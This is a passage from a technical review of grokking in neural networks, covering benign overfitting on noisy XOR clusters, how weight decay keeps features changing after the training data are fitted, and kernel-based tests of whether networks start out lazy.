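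Units with positive output weights now contribute terms of the form ReLU(b), and units with negative ones contribute −ReLU(−b). These add up to b, so in a wide network the bends in the ReLU cancel. Each example activates about half of the units, which gives

f(x) ≈ (η/8n) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ · x.

This is a linear classifier. On training example k, the sum includes yₖ|xₖ|², which always has the sign of the given label. The other terms are small because random vectors in high dimensions are almost at right angles. In the experiment, the example's own term is about 41,250, while the other 199 typically add up to about 13,000, with either sign. The network therefore fits flipped labels as easily as correct ones.

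The sum has no term for a new input. The inputs x and −x also share a label, as they do for Kumar and colleagues' quadratic target, so this linear classifier gets exactly one of each pair right.

### How the units find the clusters

To generalize, units with positive output weights have to align with μ₁ or −μ₁, and units with negative ones with μ₂ or −μ₂.

Take a positive unit that happens to start out active on slightly more correctly labeled examples near μ₁ than near −μ₁. The two groups pull it in opposite directions, so the surplus, typically on the order of √n examples, decides which way it moves. After one step, the unit is active on every correctly labeled example near μ₁. The surplus is then on the order of n, and the unit's component along μ₁ grows steadily, in proportion to

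η|μ|²t/√m

after t steps.

A correctly labeled example near μ₁ pushes an active negative unit away so hard that the unit is inactive on that example at the next step. Examples near −μ₁ then push it back, and over time these pushes nearly cancel. Apart from a fixed amount left over from the first steps, the average negative unit's component along μ₁ grows at most about √(log n / n) times as fast as that of the aligned positive units. Ignoring constants, this bound is 0.16 for 200 examples and 0.02 for 20,000.

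Inputs near μ₁ eventually activate mainly one group of positive units, and inputs near −μ₁ activate another. The output is then positive in both clusters, which a linear classifier can't achieve.

The network still fits the flipped labels because it memorizes each one in the direction of that example's own noise. For a flipped example near μ₁, each step adds a term proportional to d to the negative units' response. The cluster as a whole adds at most a term proportional to n|μ|², which the assumptions keep below d/n. A new input near μ₁ is almost orthogonal to the flipped example's noise, so the memorized error hardly affects it.

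### Fitted labels, unchanged loss

Throughout the theorem's time window, the network's outputs match the labels only in sign. They stay so small that the slope of the loss on each example remains within 2/n^1.5 of its starting size of 1/2. By a rough calculation, the training loss in the main experiment starts at log 2, about 0.693, and after 15 steps has fallen by on the order of a billionth. By Kumar and colleagues' distinction, this is grokking in accuracy but not in loss.

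Late margin maximization doesn't explain this grokking either. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* attributes grokking without weight decay in classification to the implicit bias of the training algorithm, but Lyu and Li's margin theorem doesn't apply here yet. For logistic loss, the theorem requires an average loss below (log 2)/n, and the average here is still almost log 2.

### Linear in the input, but not lazy

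After one training step, Xu and colleagues' network is approximately linear in its input x, whereas a lazy network is linear in its weights.

Its features have in fact changed a great deal. One of the theorem's assumptions is

ωnm^(3/2)d ≤ η|μ|²,

where ω is the standard deviation of the initial weights. Together with the assumption that d is at least Cn²|μ|², this makes the first update to a typical unit longer than the unit's initial weight vector by a factor of at least the order of n^2.5 m.

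The gradient for unit j is aⱼx when the unit is active and zero otherwise, so the features change only when units switch on or off. Many units switch at the first step, when a typical positive unit goes from being active on about half of the correctly labeled examples in its preferred cluster to all of them.

A lazy network would produce the same linear classifier. At initialization, about a quarter of the units are active on both inputs in a nearly orthogonal pair, so the kernel is close to x · x′/4. One step of training with this fixed kernel, starting from zero output, gives the formula for f(x) above, including the factor η/8n. The linear classifier therefore comes from the geometry of the data, and finding one early in training doesn't show that the network is lazy.

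Kernel distance on the training set could also fail to show the difference. The training inputs are nearly orthogonal, so the kernel matrix is almost diagonal. Its diagonal entries are |xᵢ|² times the share of units active on example i. That share is about one half both before and after the first step, according to the proof's account of which units switch.

The network learns features from the first step, so the theorem proves a transition from a linear classifier to a nonlinear one rather than a lazy-to-rich transition.

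The same data may also allow a genuinely lazy start. Xu and colleagues repeated their experiment with a learning rate of 10⁻¹⁶ instead of 10⁻¹². Overfitting and generalization both came later, but in the same order. Rough estimates from the published settings suggest how the two runs differ:

| | Learning rate 10⁻¹² | Learning rate 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Length of first update, relative to a unit's initial weights | 0.8 | 0.00008 |
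| Steps until every training label is fitted | 1 | About 70 |
| Movement of the weights by then | About 80% | Less than 1% |

In the slower run, the network fits the labels before its features have changed much, as the lazy-to-rich account requires. This happens because the initial outputs are so small (about 10⁻¹³) that a tiny movement of the weights corrects their signs, not because the output scale is large.

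Even the faster run doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumption about the first step. If an example activates a unit at initialization, the first update changes the unit's response to that example by about 16 times the typical initial response, which is still enough to change many activations.

### A stronger signal removes the delay

*Random Feature Amplification* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) had already studied the same kind of network on XOR clusters with flipped labels. The first gradient step there is also large compared with the initial weights. It raises a typical unit's correlation with at least one cluster center from the order of 1/√d to a constant, so this network also learns features immediately.

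The main difference is signal strength. With the noise variance set to 1, Frei and colleagues require |μ|² to be at least a large multiple of d, whereas Xu and colleagues require it to be at most d/(Cn²). With the stronger signal, examples from the same cluster point in nearly the same direction, so the term from an example with a flipped label no longer outweighs those of its neighbors. The network therefore can't easily memorize that example.

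Frei and colleagues proved that after 1 + 1/(4η) steps, the network assigns every training example its true label. Its predictions therefore differ from all the flipped labels, and its error on noisy test data is close to the share of flipped labels. It generalizes without overfitting first. The guarantee holds only at that stopping time, so longer training might still fit the flipped labels.

Both networks learn features from the start, but only the one with the weaker signal groks, so grokking doesn't require a lazy start. In this setting, the delay depends on how easily the network can memorize individual examples before it learns the clusters.

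### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem guarantees that test accuracy is at chance right after the first step and near-perfect from step Cn^0.01, but accuracy could rise suddenly or gradually in between. The units' components along the cluster centers grow steadily, which gives no particular reason to expect a jump. The factor n^0.01 is about 1.05 for 200 examples and stays below 2 until n reaches about 10³⁰, so in practice the constant C sets the bound on the delay. The bound doesn't show how the delay depends on the learning rate or initialization. *To Grok Grokking* presents its bounds for ridge regression as the first rigorous ones to do so.

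The theorem's assumptions are also far from the experimental settings. Together, the conditions on the signal and the dimension require d to be at least C⁴n^5.02. With 200 examples, even with C set to 1, that is about 360 billion dimensions, compared with 40,000 in the experiment. One part of the proof also takes C to be at least 150, which leaves the window from Cn^0.01 to √n steps empty unless there are at least about 28,000 examples. The experiments therefore show that the effect occurs well outside the conditions the theorem covers, but they can't confirm the theorem's exact rates.

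The proof requires near-orthogonality. Xu and colleagues note that overfitting was less benign in earlier experiments when the dimension was small relative to the number of examples, and they leave a precise account of this as an open question.

The upper limit of √n steps comes from the proof, which needs every example to have almost the same weight in the gradient. Otherwise, the flipped examples could gain too much influence. *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (Meng, Zou and Cao, 2023) follows a related network until its training loss is close to zero. Each input has two parts, one containing only the signal and the other only noise. With noise variance σ², the final test error is close to the best possible when n|μ|⁴ is above a constant times σ⁴d. It exceeds the best possible error by a constant amount when n|μ|⁴ is below a smaller constant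 times σ⁴d.

Benign overfitting can thus last until the end of training, at least in that network. The threshold is also much lower than the signal strength Xu and colleagues require. With σ = 1, the threshold is a |μ|² on the order of √(d/n), which is about 14 in Xu and colleagues' main experiment, where |μ|² was 1,250. But Meng and colleagues' main theorem is about the trained network and doesn't establish an early phase of catastrophic overfitting.

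### Later work on XOR

If the delay is the time needed to find the four cluster directions, supplying those directions should remove it. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Let Me Grok for You* on a version of the task without flipped labels, with two informative inputs of size 1 and 79,998 irrelevant ones of size 0.05. With 400 examples and standard initial weights, a network with 2,048 hidden units overfitted by epoch 5 and began to generalize around epoch 80.

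They then trained a network with only three hidden units. The task has four directions to learn, so this network can't get more than 75% of inputs right, but it reliably found three of the directions. When a larger network received its inputs through these three learned features, the delay disappeared. Under assumptions based on these experiments, they proved that the larger network needs only one step to fit the training data and generalize.

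The feature-learning explanation predicts this, but the transfer both provides useful features and reduces 80,000 inputs to three numbers, which removes the near-orthogonality that makes memorization easy. The result doesn't separate these two effects. *Let Me Grok for You* also reports that grokking on modular addition persisted after careful tuning of the initialization scale, which suggests that the kernel regime may not be the only cause of grokking.

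Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, removed the clusters. Their inputs are ordinary Gaussian vectors, and the label depends on whether the first two coordinates have the same sign, so many examples lie very close to the decision boundary. They proved that the units still gather around four directions, and that this takes on the order of d examples, up to logarithmic factors. This kind of alignment therefore doesn't require separated clusters. But they use new examples at every step, so the network has no fixed training set to memorize and can't grok.

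Known guarantees for lazy networks require more data. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) gives a kernel-based error bound of order d²/n for a version of XOR in which relevant and irrelevant inputs are the same size. In its experiments with two-layer ReLU networks, test error also scaled as d²/n. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) obtains a bound of the same order, up to logarithmic factors, for XOR clusters and quadratic activations. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that a lazy network must fail with fewer examples.

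Memorizing flipped labels before generalizing also occurs outside ReLU networks and XOR data. *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (2024) finds grokking in an attention model trained with label noise when its overfitting is benign. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) uses the noisy XOR clusters to test methods that might speed up grokking. Homeostasis, which regulates how active each hidden unit is, gave the most consistent benefit across this task and sparse parity.

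## What keeps features changing after the training data are fitted?

Gradient descent on squared error changes the weights in proportion to the training errors r, so the training data cause little further change in the weights once those errors are close to zero. Yet in many cases of grokking, the features that generalize develop only after this point, so something else must be changing them. Three theories from 2025 and 2026 attribute this later change to weight decay.

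A model with two weights is enough to show what weight decay can do. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, trained f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to add two numbers, using the single example 1 + 1 = 2 and starting from weights of −1 and 1. With the loss ½r² and the penalty (λ/2)|w|², the sum s = w₁ + w₂ and the difference u = w₂ − w₁ change independently:

ds/dt = −2(s − 2) − λs and du/dt = −λu.

The model's output for 1 + 1 is s, the sum of its weights, so the training error depends only on s, which settles almost at once. The weights are then close to 0 and 2, and the model gets 1 + 1 right but outputs 6 for 1 + 3. The difference between the weights doesn't affect the output for the training example, so only weight decay acts on it. The difference shrinks as e^(−λt), and the weights drift toward 1 and 1, the correct rule. At λ = 0.01, the squared training error initially takes about 0.6 units of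 time to fall tenfold, while the squared test error takes about 115.

Weight decay also makes the sum settle at 4/(2 + λ), or 1.990 instead of 2, so a small training error never goes away. The drift and the leftover error also occur in networks. The two-weight model has fixed features, but a network's gradients depend on its weights, so the same drift can change the network's features.

### Sliding along the solutions that fit

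*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, by Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, proves that a large class of models trains in this way when weight decay is small. The weights start from a fixed point w₀ and follow gradient flow on F(w) + (λ/2)|w|², where F is the training loss. As λ goes to zero:

- Over any fixed stretch of time, the path approaches the one that training would take without weight decay. In a network with enough weights, that path normally ends at a solution that fits the data.
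- With time measured in units of 1/λ, the path approaches a slide along the set of such solutions. The slide starts where training without weight decay would end, and its velocity is −Pw, where P keeps only the part of w that points along the set.

Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero with strength λ. The part of this pull that points away from the set of weights that fit the training data would raise the training loss, so the loss gradient cancels it. Nothing opposes the part that points along the set, so it keeps moving the weights. They take time proportional to 1/λ to move a given distance, or a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate.

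In concurrent work, Musat proved a similar result and showed why the loss doesn't interfere with movement along the zero-loss set. Near the set, the loss gradient is almost perpendicular to it, and the cosine of the angle between them shrinks at least in proportion to the distance from the set. Musat also trained small two-layer ReLU networks on modular addition and compared each weight update with the direction along the set that reduces the weight norm fastest. The updates matched this direction most closely while the networks were grokking.

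The theorem by Boursier and colleagues needs three main assumptions. The loss must be smooth, which excludes ReLU networks. The weights must stay bounded when there is no weight decay, which excludes classification tasks that the network can solve perfectly, because its weights then grow without bound. Finally, the solutions must form a smooth surface, and the loss must curve upward at some minimum rate in every direction that leaves that surface.

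Under these assumptions, the final weights approach KKT points of minimizing the norm among the solutions. Lyu and colleagues proved a related result for homogeneous networks, but it guarantees only that the weights come close to such a KKT point at some time during training. The newer theorem applies to the final weights and doesn't require homogeneity or large initial weights.

The theorem doesn't show that test error falls, because it makes no assumptions about the data. Boursier and colleagues rely on experiments to show that. In one, they hid half the entries of a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 and fitted the rest with λ = 0.001. All the singular values of the fitted matrix quickly became large. Around time 100, all but three began to shrink, and by about 10,000 the model had recovered the hidden entries. In another, a ReLU network with 100 hidden units fitted 10 points on a simple curve by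 time 1 and reached a solution that generalized much better by about 100,000. Since 1/λ was 1,000, the times from 100 to 100,000 range from a tenth of 1/λ to a hundred times 1/λ. The theorem explains how the delay scales with λ but doesn't predict its length.

The matrix example also shows a gap in the theorem. The solutions form a smooth surface only if the points where the weight matrices lose rank are excluded, and those points include the low-rank solutions that generalize. The theorem can therefore describe how the weights drift toward these solutions, but not how they reach them.

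### Where the factor log κ comes from

For homogeneous networks with large initial weights, Lyu and colleagues found a transition time of (1/λ) log κ, where λ is the weight decay and κ is the scale of the initial weights. This is consistent with the 1/λ time scale in the work of Boursier and colleagues, who keep the initial weights fixed as λ shrinks, so log κ is a constant. Lyu and colleagues instead let κ grow as λ shrinks, so log κ grows without bound. For example, if λ = κ^(−1.5), then log κ = ⅔ log(1/λ).

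The two-weight model shows the origin of the logarithm. If the difference u starts at κ, weight decay needs a time of (1/λ) log κ to shrink it to 1. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives the corresponding law for any model that is linear in its weights and trains on squared error with momentum β. When weight decay is weak, the number of steps is approximately

((1 − β)/(ηλ)) log(A/ε).

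Here A is the initial size of the weight component that changes predictions on new inputs but not on the training set, and ε is the size at which it no longer matters. Momentum of 0.9 thus shortens the delay tenfold if the weight penalty is part of the loss. If the optimizer instead shrinks the weights in a separate step, the factor 1 − β disappears.

In Lyu and colleagues' setting, the kernel keeps nearly the same direction for most of this time, so a network can move between solutions that fit the training data without learning features.

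### The error that weight decay leaves behind

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, by Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, starts from the leftover training error. If weight decay shrinks every weight at the relative rate λ, the output of a homogeneous network of degree L shrinks at the relative rate Lλ. Adding this to the usual equation for the errors gives

dr/dt = −Kr − Lλ(r + y),

because the output is r + y. Suppose the kernel K stays fixed. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue Λ, the error then settles where the two terms cancel, at

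r = −[Lλ/(Λ + Lλ)] y.

The network undershoots the target by this fraction. In the two-weight model, L = 1 and Λ = 2, so the formula gives λ/(2 + λ), which is the shortfall found above.

For a two-layer network with L = 2 and λ = 0.001, the undershoot depends strongly on Λ:

| Kernel eigenvalue Λ | Error that remains with weight decay | Error at time 1,000 without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | Practically zero |
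| 0.01 | 17% | 0.005% |
| 0.002 | 50% | 14% |

The network fits the training data almost perfectly along the kernel's strong directions, so training accuracy can reach 100% while large errors remain along the weak directions, which the current features represent poorly. These remaining errors continue to change the features. Without weight decay, the errors all eventually disappear, and the features stop changing.

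In this formula, λ is defined for a loss that sums the squared errors. Most code averages them instead, which makes the same weight decay setting much stronger. In one of Pracher and colleagues' runs on addition modulo 97, a setting of 0.000025 was equivalent to λ = 2.9.

### How the leftover error can strengthen the kernel

The same errors that change the output also change the kernel. For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, Pracher and colleagues follow a single direction of the kernel, one of the waves that make up the modular addition target. If Λ is the kernel's strength in that direction, then approximately

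dΛ/dt = −cr − 2λΛ,

where c measures how much correcting the output in this direction also strengthens the kernel there. Weight decay makes r negative for a positive target. If c is positive, the first term therefore raises Λ while the second lowers it. Growth in Λ in turn reduces the error.

Replacing r with its settled value gives

dΛ/dt = 2λ[cy/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ].

The kernel stops changing when the strength of each direction reaches Λ = −λ + √(λ² + cy). Directions that contribute nothing to the target have y = 0, so their strength decays to zero, while directions that do contribute keep some strength permanently.

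The delay comes from the factor 2λ in front, which makes both the growth and the decay of the kernel proportional to the weight decay λ. When λ is small, halving it makes the process take about twice as long. Each training step advances time by η, so the number of steps scales as 1/(ηλ).

Held-out accuracy can jump even though Λ grows smoothly. The prediction for a held-out example becomes correct when the correct answer's score exceeds every other answer's score. If this happens at nearly the same kernel strength for many examples, accuracy rises abruptly.

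Pracher and colleagues assume that c is positive. They point out that neither homogeneity nor the symmetry of the task implies this, and they support the assumption by observing that task-aligned structure grows after fitting. They also treat c as constant and ignore the other directions of the kernel.

A positive c is not enough for growth, either. Consider the network f = vw, with two weights, a single input fixed at 1 and a target of 1. Its kernel is v² + w², and c is 4f, which is positive whenever the output has the right sign. At v = 10 and w = 0.1, the network already fits the target, and its kernel strength is about 100. If training starts there, weight decay lowers the strength toward 2 because the decay term outweighs the growth term. A larger network can strengthen one direction while weakening others, but whether it does must be measured.

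Replacing r with its settled value is accurate only when the error settles much faster than the kernel changes. The approximation is therefore poorest in the weakest directions, where the leftover error is largest. At Λ = 0.002 and λ = 0.001, for example, the error settles in a time of about 250, while weight decay changes the kernel over about 500.

### Two grids of networks

Pracher and colleagues tested the 1/(ηλ) time scale on addition modulo 23. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with 256 hidden units on 368 of the 529 pairs, using every combination of 84 learning rates and 90 weight decay values. Each of the 7,560 runs lasted 24,000 steps. They repeated the test with a one-block Transformer on a 42 × 45 grid of learning rates and weight decay values, with 60,000 steps per run. Both experiments used plain gradient descent and squared error.

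In both, the networks only memorized the training data at low values of ηλ and grokked at intermediate values. Too much weight decay or too high a learning rate prevented a lasting fit. In one two-layer run with strong weight decay, training accuracy reached 95% and then fell to 20%.

Among the runs that grokked, the time to generalize was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ). For the Transformer, the median time to reach 80% held-out accuracy was 0.92/(ηλ) steps. At weak weight decay, the boundary between memorizing and grokking also roughly followed η = A/λ. The fitted values of A imply that the two-layer network needed about 2.6/(ηλ) steps to grok and the Transformer about 1.0/(ηλ). The Transformer result is useful because the theory doesn't cover the Transformer's architecture, which is not homogeneous.

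The agreement is not exact. Pracher and colleagues measured the slope of the two-layer boundary directly and found that the critical learning rate fell as λ^(−1.17), whereas their more detailed curve predicts λ^(−0.90) over the same range. They had also fitted that curve to the boundary and used the observed outcomes to set the limits at which fitting fails and training becomes unstable. The grids are therefore stronger evidence for the scaling than for the mechanism.

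The fitted kernel strength of about 0.93 also doesn't seem to match the theory's starting point, a weak direction with a large leftover error. At a weight decay of 0.0001, it would leave an error of only 0.02%. Each grid used one random initialization and one data split, so the grids don't show how much the boundaries vary from run to run.

### How general is the 1/(ηλ) scaling?

Other experiments mostly find a similar dependence, but the exponents vary:

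| Source | Result |
|---|---|
| Kim | On modular addition, a slope of 1.01 on logarithmic axes against (1 − β)/(ηλ) |
| *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) | With AdamW, delay proportional to η^(−1.02) and λ^(−1.26) |
| *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) | At fixed λ, a tenfold range of learning rates changed the time sevenfold |
| *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) | Time proportional to η^(−0.50) and λ^(−0.64) |

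The last result is the clearest exception, possibly because the measured time may include a part that does not depend on weight decay, such as the time needed to fit the data, which would lower the exponent. The number of steps also differs between setups with the same ηλ. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, networks learning modular arithmetic took 9.58/(ηλ) steps on average, about ten times the median for Pracher and colleagues' Transformers.

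Even a perfect match would not be evidence of feature learning. Kim derives the same scaling for models with fixed features, and it also holds in ridge regression.

### What reaches the hidden layer

Weight decay and leftover error explain why the weights keep moving, but not which features they form. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, addresses this by following the gradient that passes from the output layer back to the hidden layer. In a two-layer network with hidden activations F, output weights V and labels Y, this gradient is

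G = (Y − FV)Vᵀ.

It is the training error multiplied by the output weights. Tian divides training into three stages.

During **lazy learning**, the hidden layer is still random, and the output layer learns to fit the labels using its features. For fixed F, the output weights converge to the ridge regression solution. If the random features can fit the labels, G shrinks until it is proportional to λ for small λ. Without weight decay, G vanishes and the hidden layer stops learning.

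**Independent feature learning.** The remaining gradient is approximately proportional to λYYᵀF, with Y and F centered to have zero mean. The column of G for each hidden unit then depends on that unit's activations alone. Each unit moves uphill on an energy function,

E(w) = ½|Yᵀσ(Xw)|²,

where w is the unit's weight vector, X contains the training inputs and σ is the activation function. The energy is high when the unit's activations correlate strongly with the labels. For addition modulo an odd number p, with σ(x) = x², Tian proved that every local maximum is a wave with a single frequency, the kind of feature that Morwani and colleagues derived from margin maximization.

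**Interacting feature learning.** As units learn, they begin to affect one another's gradients. Units with similar activations push each other apart. Once the network has learned some frequencies, the gradient moves units toward those still missing.

With all p² pairs, the maxima are features that generalize. Tian proved that these maxima remain for a random sample of on the order of p log p pairs. For p = 97, ignoring constants, that is about 440 of the 9,409 pairs. With too few pairs, new maxima that correspond to memorization can appear, and the network may then learn features without ever generalizing.

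Tian tested the role of weight decay in a network with 2,048 hidden units, trained on 2,016 pairs from addition modulo 71. With weight decay λ = 0.0002, the output weights changed first, the hidden weights changed later, and the network grokked. The network did not grok without weight decay (λ = 0). These results are averages over 15 random starts.

The near-equality of those two sizes matters because the simple form of G requires both FFᵀ and FᵀF to be close to multiples of the identity matrix. Both can be exact multiples only if the number of units nearly equals the number of examples. Tian measured deviations of up to 8% in this experiment. The theory doesn't predict how long the network takes to pass from one stage to the next.

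### Where the three theories agree

When weight decay is small, the leftover error of Pracher and colleagues is the same force that keeps the weights on the set of solutions in the theorem by Boursier and colleagues. Let J be the matrix of gradients for the training examples, so that K = JJᵀ. The weights move at the rate −Jᵀr − λw. To stay on the set of solutions, they must not change any training output, so multiplying this rate by J must give zero:

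Kr = −λJw = −Lλf.

Since f is nearly y, the error along each eigenvector has a size of about LλΛ⁻¹y, which is Pracher and colleagues' formula for small λ. The error in Tian's lazy stage has the same form, but with L = 1 and the kernel FFᵀ, because only the output layer is learning.

The theories therefore don't offer competing sources of movement. Weight decay pulls on the weights, the network fits the labels slightly less well, and the resulting error sends a gradient back through the features. They differ in what they follow and in what they establish:

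| Theory | What it follows | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boursier and colleagues | All the weights | The slide toward smaller norm, for smooth losses and bounded weights | Whether the new solution generalizes |
| Pracher and colleagues | One direction of the kernel | The leftover error under a fixed kernel | Whether the error strengthens useful directions |
| Tian | Each hidden unit | Which features maximize the energy | When each stage begins |

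Classification can follow a different order. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer ReLU network on 75% of the addition table modulo p = 23, using cross-entropy, AdamW and a weight decay of 2.0. By about step 2,200, the network had memorized the training pairs and also gave correct answers for their mirror images, (b, a) for each (a, b), but it failed on all other test pairs.

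Test loss then dropped sharply while the weight norm was still rising. Each hidden unit already had one dominant frequency, which kept growing while the others faded. The norm began to fall only after about step 10,000, when test accuracy was already close to 100%. He and colleagues attribute the fading of the other frequencies to weight decay and the continued growth to the training loss, which never reaches exactly zero with cross-entropy.

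Most of the improvement in this run therefore came before the phase that resembles a gradual move toward smaller norm. This result doesn't contradict the theorem by Boursier and colleagues, which does not cover this kind of classification, but it shows that weight decay can help select features while the total norm is growing.

### What moves features without weight decay?

Errors in weak kernel directions fade slowly, so even without weight decay they can drive feature learning after the network has fitted most of the labels. The grokking in Kumar and colleagues' polynomial model is consistent with this.

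Tian's analysis describes the same opportunity from the hidden layer's side. If the output weights start small, the useful part of G at first grows in proportion to time, and it fades only when the output layer has nearly fitted the labels. Anything that strengthens or prolongs this early signal can let feature learning begin without weight decay:

- **A large initial learning rate.** Andrey Gromov reported grokking without regularization in this case, and Tian confirmed it.
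- **A slower fit.** Tian suggests that plain gradient descent takes longer than the Adam optimizer to fit the output layer, which gives the hidden layer more time. This might explain why Kumar and colleagues' network grokked modular addition without weight decay while Tian's did not. But theirs also trained on 90% of the table instead of 40%.
- **A different softmax.** Lucas Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponentials in softmax with a function that grows more slowly. By Tian's account, this keeps the training error from vanishing too soon.

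Tian also calculates that the early signal grows in proportion to the output scale α. Kumar and colleagues found that a larger α slows grokking, though Tian cites them as finding the opposite. Their result is still compatible with the calculation, because they divided the learning rate by α², which turns a factor of α into 1/α.

Outside this setting, classification losses and label noise can also keep features changing after the network fits the labels. In Xu and colleagues' XOR network, the loss has barely fallen by that point, which can have the same effect.

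Too much weight decay can prevent grokking. In the model studied in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, when the useful feature is very weak, even a weight decay strength of λ = 0.00001 keeps the network from reaching 95% test accuracy, because the penalty holds that feature's coefficient too low. With a stronger feature, the network groks at every value of λ tested.

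## Does the network behave like a fixed kernel before it groks?

According to the lazy-to-rich account, a network's kernel stays nearly constant while the network fits its training data. Researchers can check this by measuring the kernel during training. The account best describes networks trained by plain gradient descent on squared error. In most of the other networks researchers have measured, including Transformers, the features begin to change well before test accuracy rises.

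### Three measurements

The most direct test is to train both the network and its linearization around the initial weights, using the same starting weights, data and optimizer. If the network is lazy, the two models' predictions stay close until both have fitted the training data. Comparing predictions on test inputs is more informative than comparing training loss, because two quite different models can fit the same data at a similar speed.

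Kernel distance compares the initial kernel matrix K₀ with the current one, K:

distance = 1 − ⟨K₀, K⟩ / (‖K₀‖‖K‖),

where ⟨K₀, K⟩ multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the results. The distance is 0 if one kernel is a positive multiple of the other.

The third measurement is kernel-task alignment, the score yᵀKy / (‖K‖‖y‖²), computed with the current kernel instead of the initial one.

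A case with two training examples shows why kernel distance isn't enough by itself. Suppose that K₀ is the identity matrix, so the network treats the examples as unrelated, and that training raises both off-diagonal entries from 0 to 0.5. Then ⟨K₀, K⟩ is 2, the norms are √2 and √2.5, and the distance is 1 − 2/√5, or 0.106. This number doesn't depend on the labels, but the alignment does:

| Labels | Alignment before | Alignment after |
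|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| (1, −1) | 0.71 | 0.32 |

The same change in the kernel's value for two examples helps if they share a label and hurts if they don't. Kernel distance therefore measures how much the features have changed, but not whether they have improved.

### Large changes with a small kernel distance

Kernel distance also ignores any change in the kernel's overall size. If all the weights of a homogeneous network of degree L are multiplied by c, differentiating f(cw, x) = cᴸf(w, x) with respect to w gives

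∇f(cw, x) = cᴸ⁻¹ ∇f(w, x),

so every entry of the kernel is multiplied by the same factor, c²ᴸ⁻², and the distance stays at zero. This is usually an advantage, because weights that only shrink haven't learned any features.

Two tests of laziness can give different results. If weight decay halves all the weights of a two-layer ReLU network, the kernel shrinks to a quarter of its size and the network corrects its errors a quarter as fast. The linearized model keeps the original kernel, so its loss curve separates from the network's even though the directions of the network's features have not changed.

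A more serious problem is that kernel distance can stay near zero while a network learns exactly the features it needs. The polynomial model of Kumar and colleagues is an example. Take d = 100 inputs, activation curvature ε = 0.1 and output scale α = 1, and let |β|² = 100, which makes the average label ½. To learn the target, the network has to add ββᵀ/(αε) to the weight matrix M, which multiplies the weight variance along β by about a thousand. The kernel then changes by

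(ε/α)(x · x′)(β · x)(β · x′).

Because of the factor ε/α, this change is typically only about a tenth as large as the kernel's main term, x · x′. The kernel distance, averaged over random pairs of inputs, is about 0.005, but the alignment rises about 84-fold, from roughly 0.0004 to 0.03. Anyone who measured only kernel distance would call this network lazy, although it has learned the target perfectly.

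Alignment is also an imperfect measure of feature learning. Chi-Ning Chou and colleagues trained two-layer networks on clusters of Gaussian points, varying the effective learning rate to produce five degrees of feature learning. At some points in training, both alignment and the distance the weights had moved ranked the five networks incorrectly by degree of feature learning.

### Evidence for an early fixed kernel

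The polynomial model comes closest to matching the fixed-kernel account, because it fits linear functions before its weights start to align with β. This evidence is indirect, because a kernel that had already changed slightly would also favor linear functions.

Kumar and colleagues also compared two networks, both trained with AdamW, with their linearizations. One, a student network trained to copy a teacher, followed its linearization until the loss had halved, then diverged from it. This supports an early lazy phase, but a short one. The student network is also a poor example of grokking, because the delay appears only in accuracy.

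The other network, the one-layer Transformer that learns modular addition, left its linearization quickly even though it grokked. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, citing a proof that weight decay makes a network's kernel change at a rate proportional to λ. They also note that the weight norm rises sharply at about the same time, possibly because of the adaptive optimizer. They conclude that a lazy-to-rich transition is a sufficient but not necessary cause of delayed feature learning.

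For the Transformer, this result rules out the simplest version of the account, in which the network follows its linearization until it has fitted the data. It doesn't show that useful features formed early, because a change in the size of the weights can also make a network diverge from its linearization.

### Kernel movement before test accuracy rises

Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues (2024), in *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry*, found that in image classification the kernel had changed substantially from its initial state before test performance began to improve. Manifold capacity, which measures how easily a linear classifier can separate the network's internal representations of different classes, rose rapidly at the same time as test performance. It did not rise sharply when generalization wasn't delayed.

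The kernel's early movement conflicts with the idea that it stays fixed until grokking. The kernel could still stay fixed until the network has fitted its training data, if features start to change then and take a long time to become useful. To test this, researchers need to know how far the kernel has moved when the network fits its training data, not only when test accuracy rises.

### Encoder and readout

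Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, followed the features in more detail by splitting each network into two parts:

f(x) = Wφ(x).

The encoder φ, which is everything up to the last hidden layer, turns an input into a list of numbers called a representation. The readout W, which is the final linear layer, turns the representation into a score for each possible answer. In a lazy network, the representations would hardly change during training.

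They trained networks on three tasks:

- **Modular addition** with p = 113. There are 6,328 unordered pairs of different numbers, and the networks trained on 50% or 60% of them.
- **Permutation composition**, in which the network has to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. There are 120 reorderings and so 14,400 pairs, of which the networks saw 40% or 42%.
- **Sparse parity**, in which each input is a list of 40 numbers, all 1 or −1, and the label is the product of three of them. The network has to discover which three from 1,000 or 1,200 examples.

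For each task, they trained a fully connected network and a one-block Transformer from three random starts each. Every combination grokked, though the Transformer trained on parity did so from only one of its three starts.

They measured the quality of the representations by their critical dimension. This is roughly the number of dimensions a random subspace needs for a linear boundary to separate two classes half the time after their representations are projected onto it, so a lower value is better. It is a stricter test than whether a good boundary exists. Two long, parallel clouds of points have the same best boundary however long they are, but longer clouds overlap more in a random projection.

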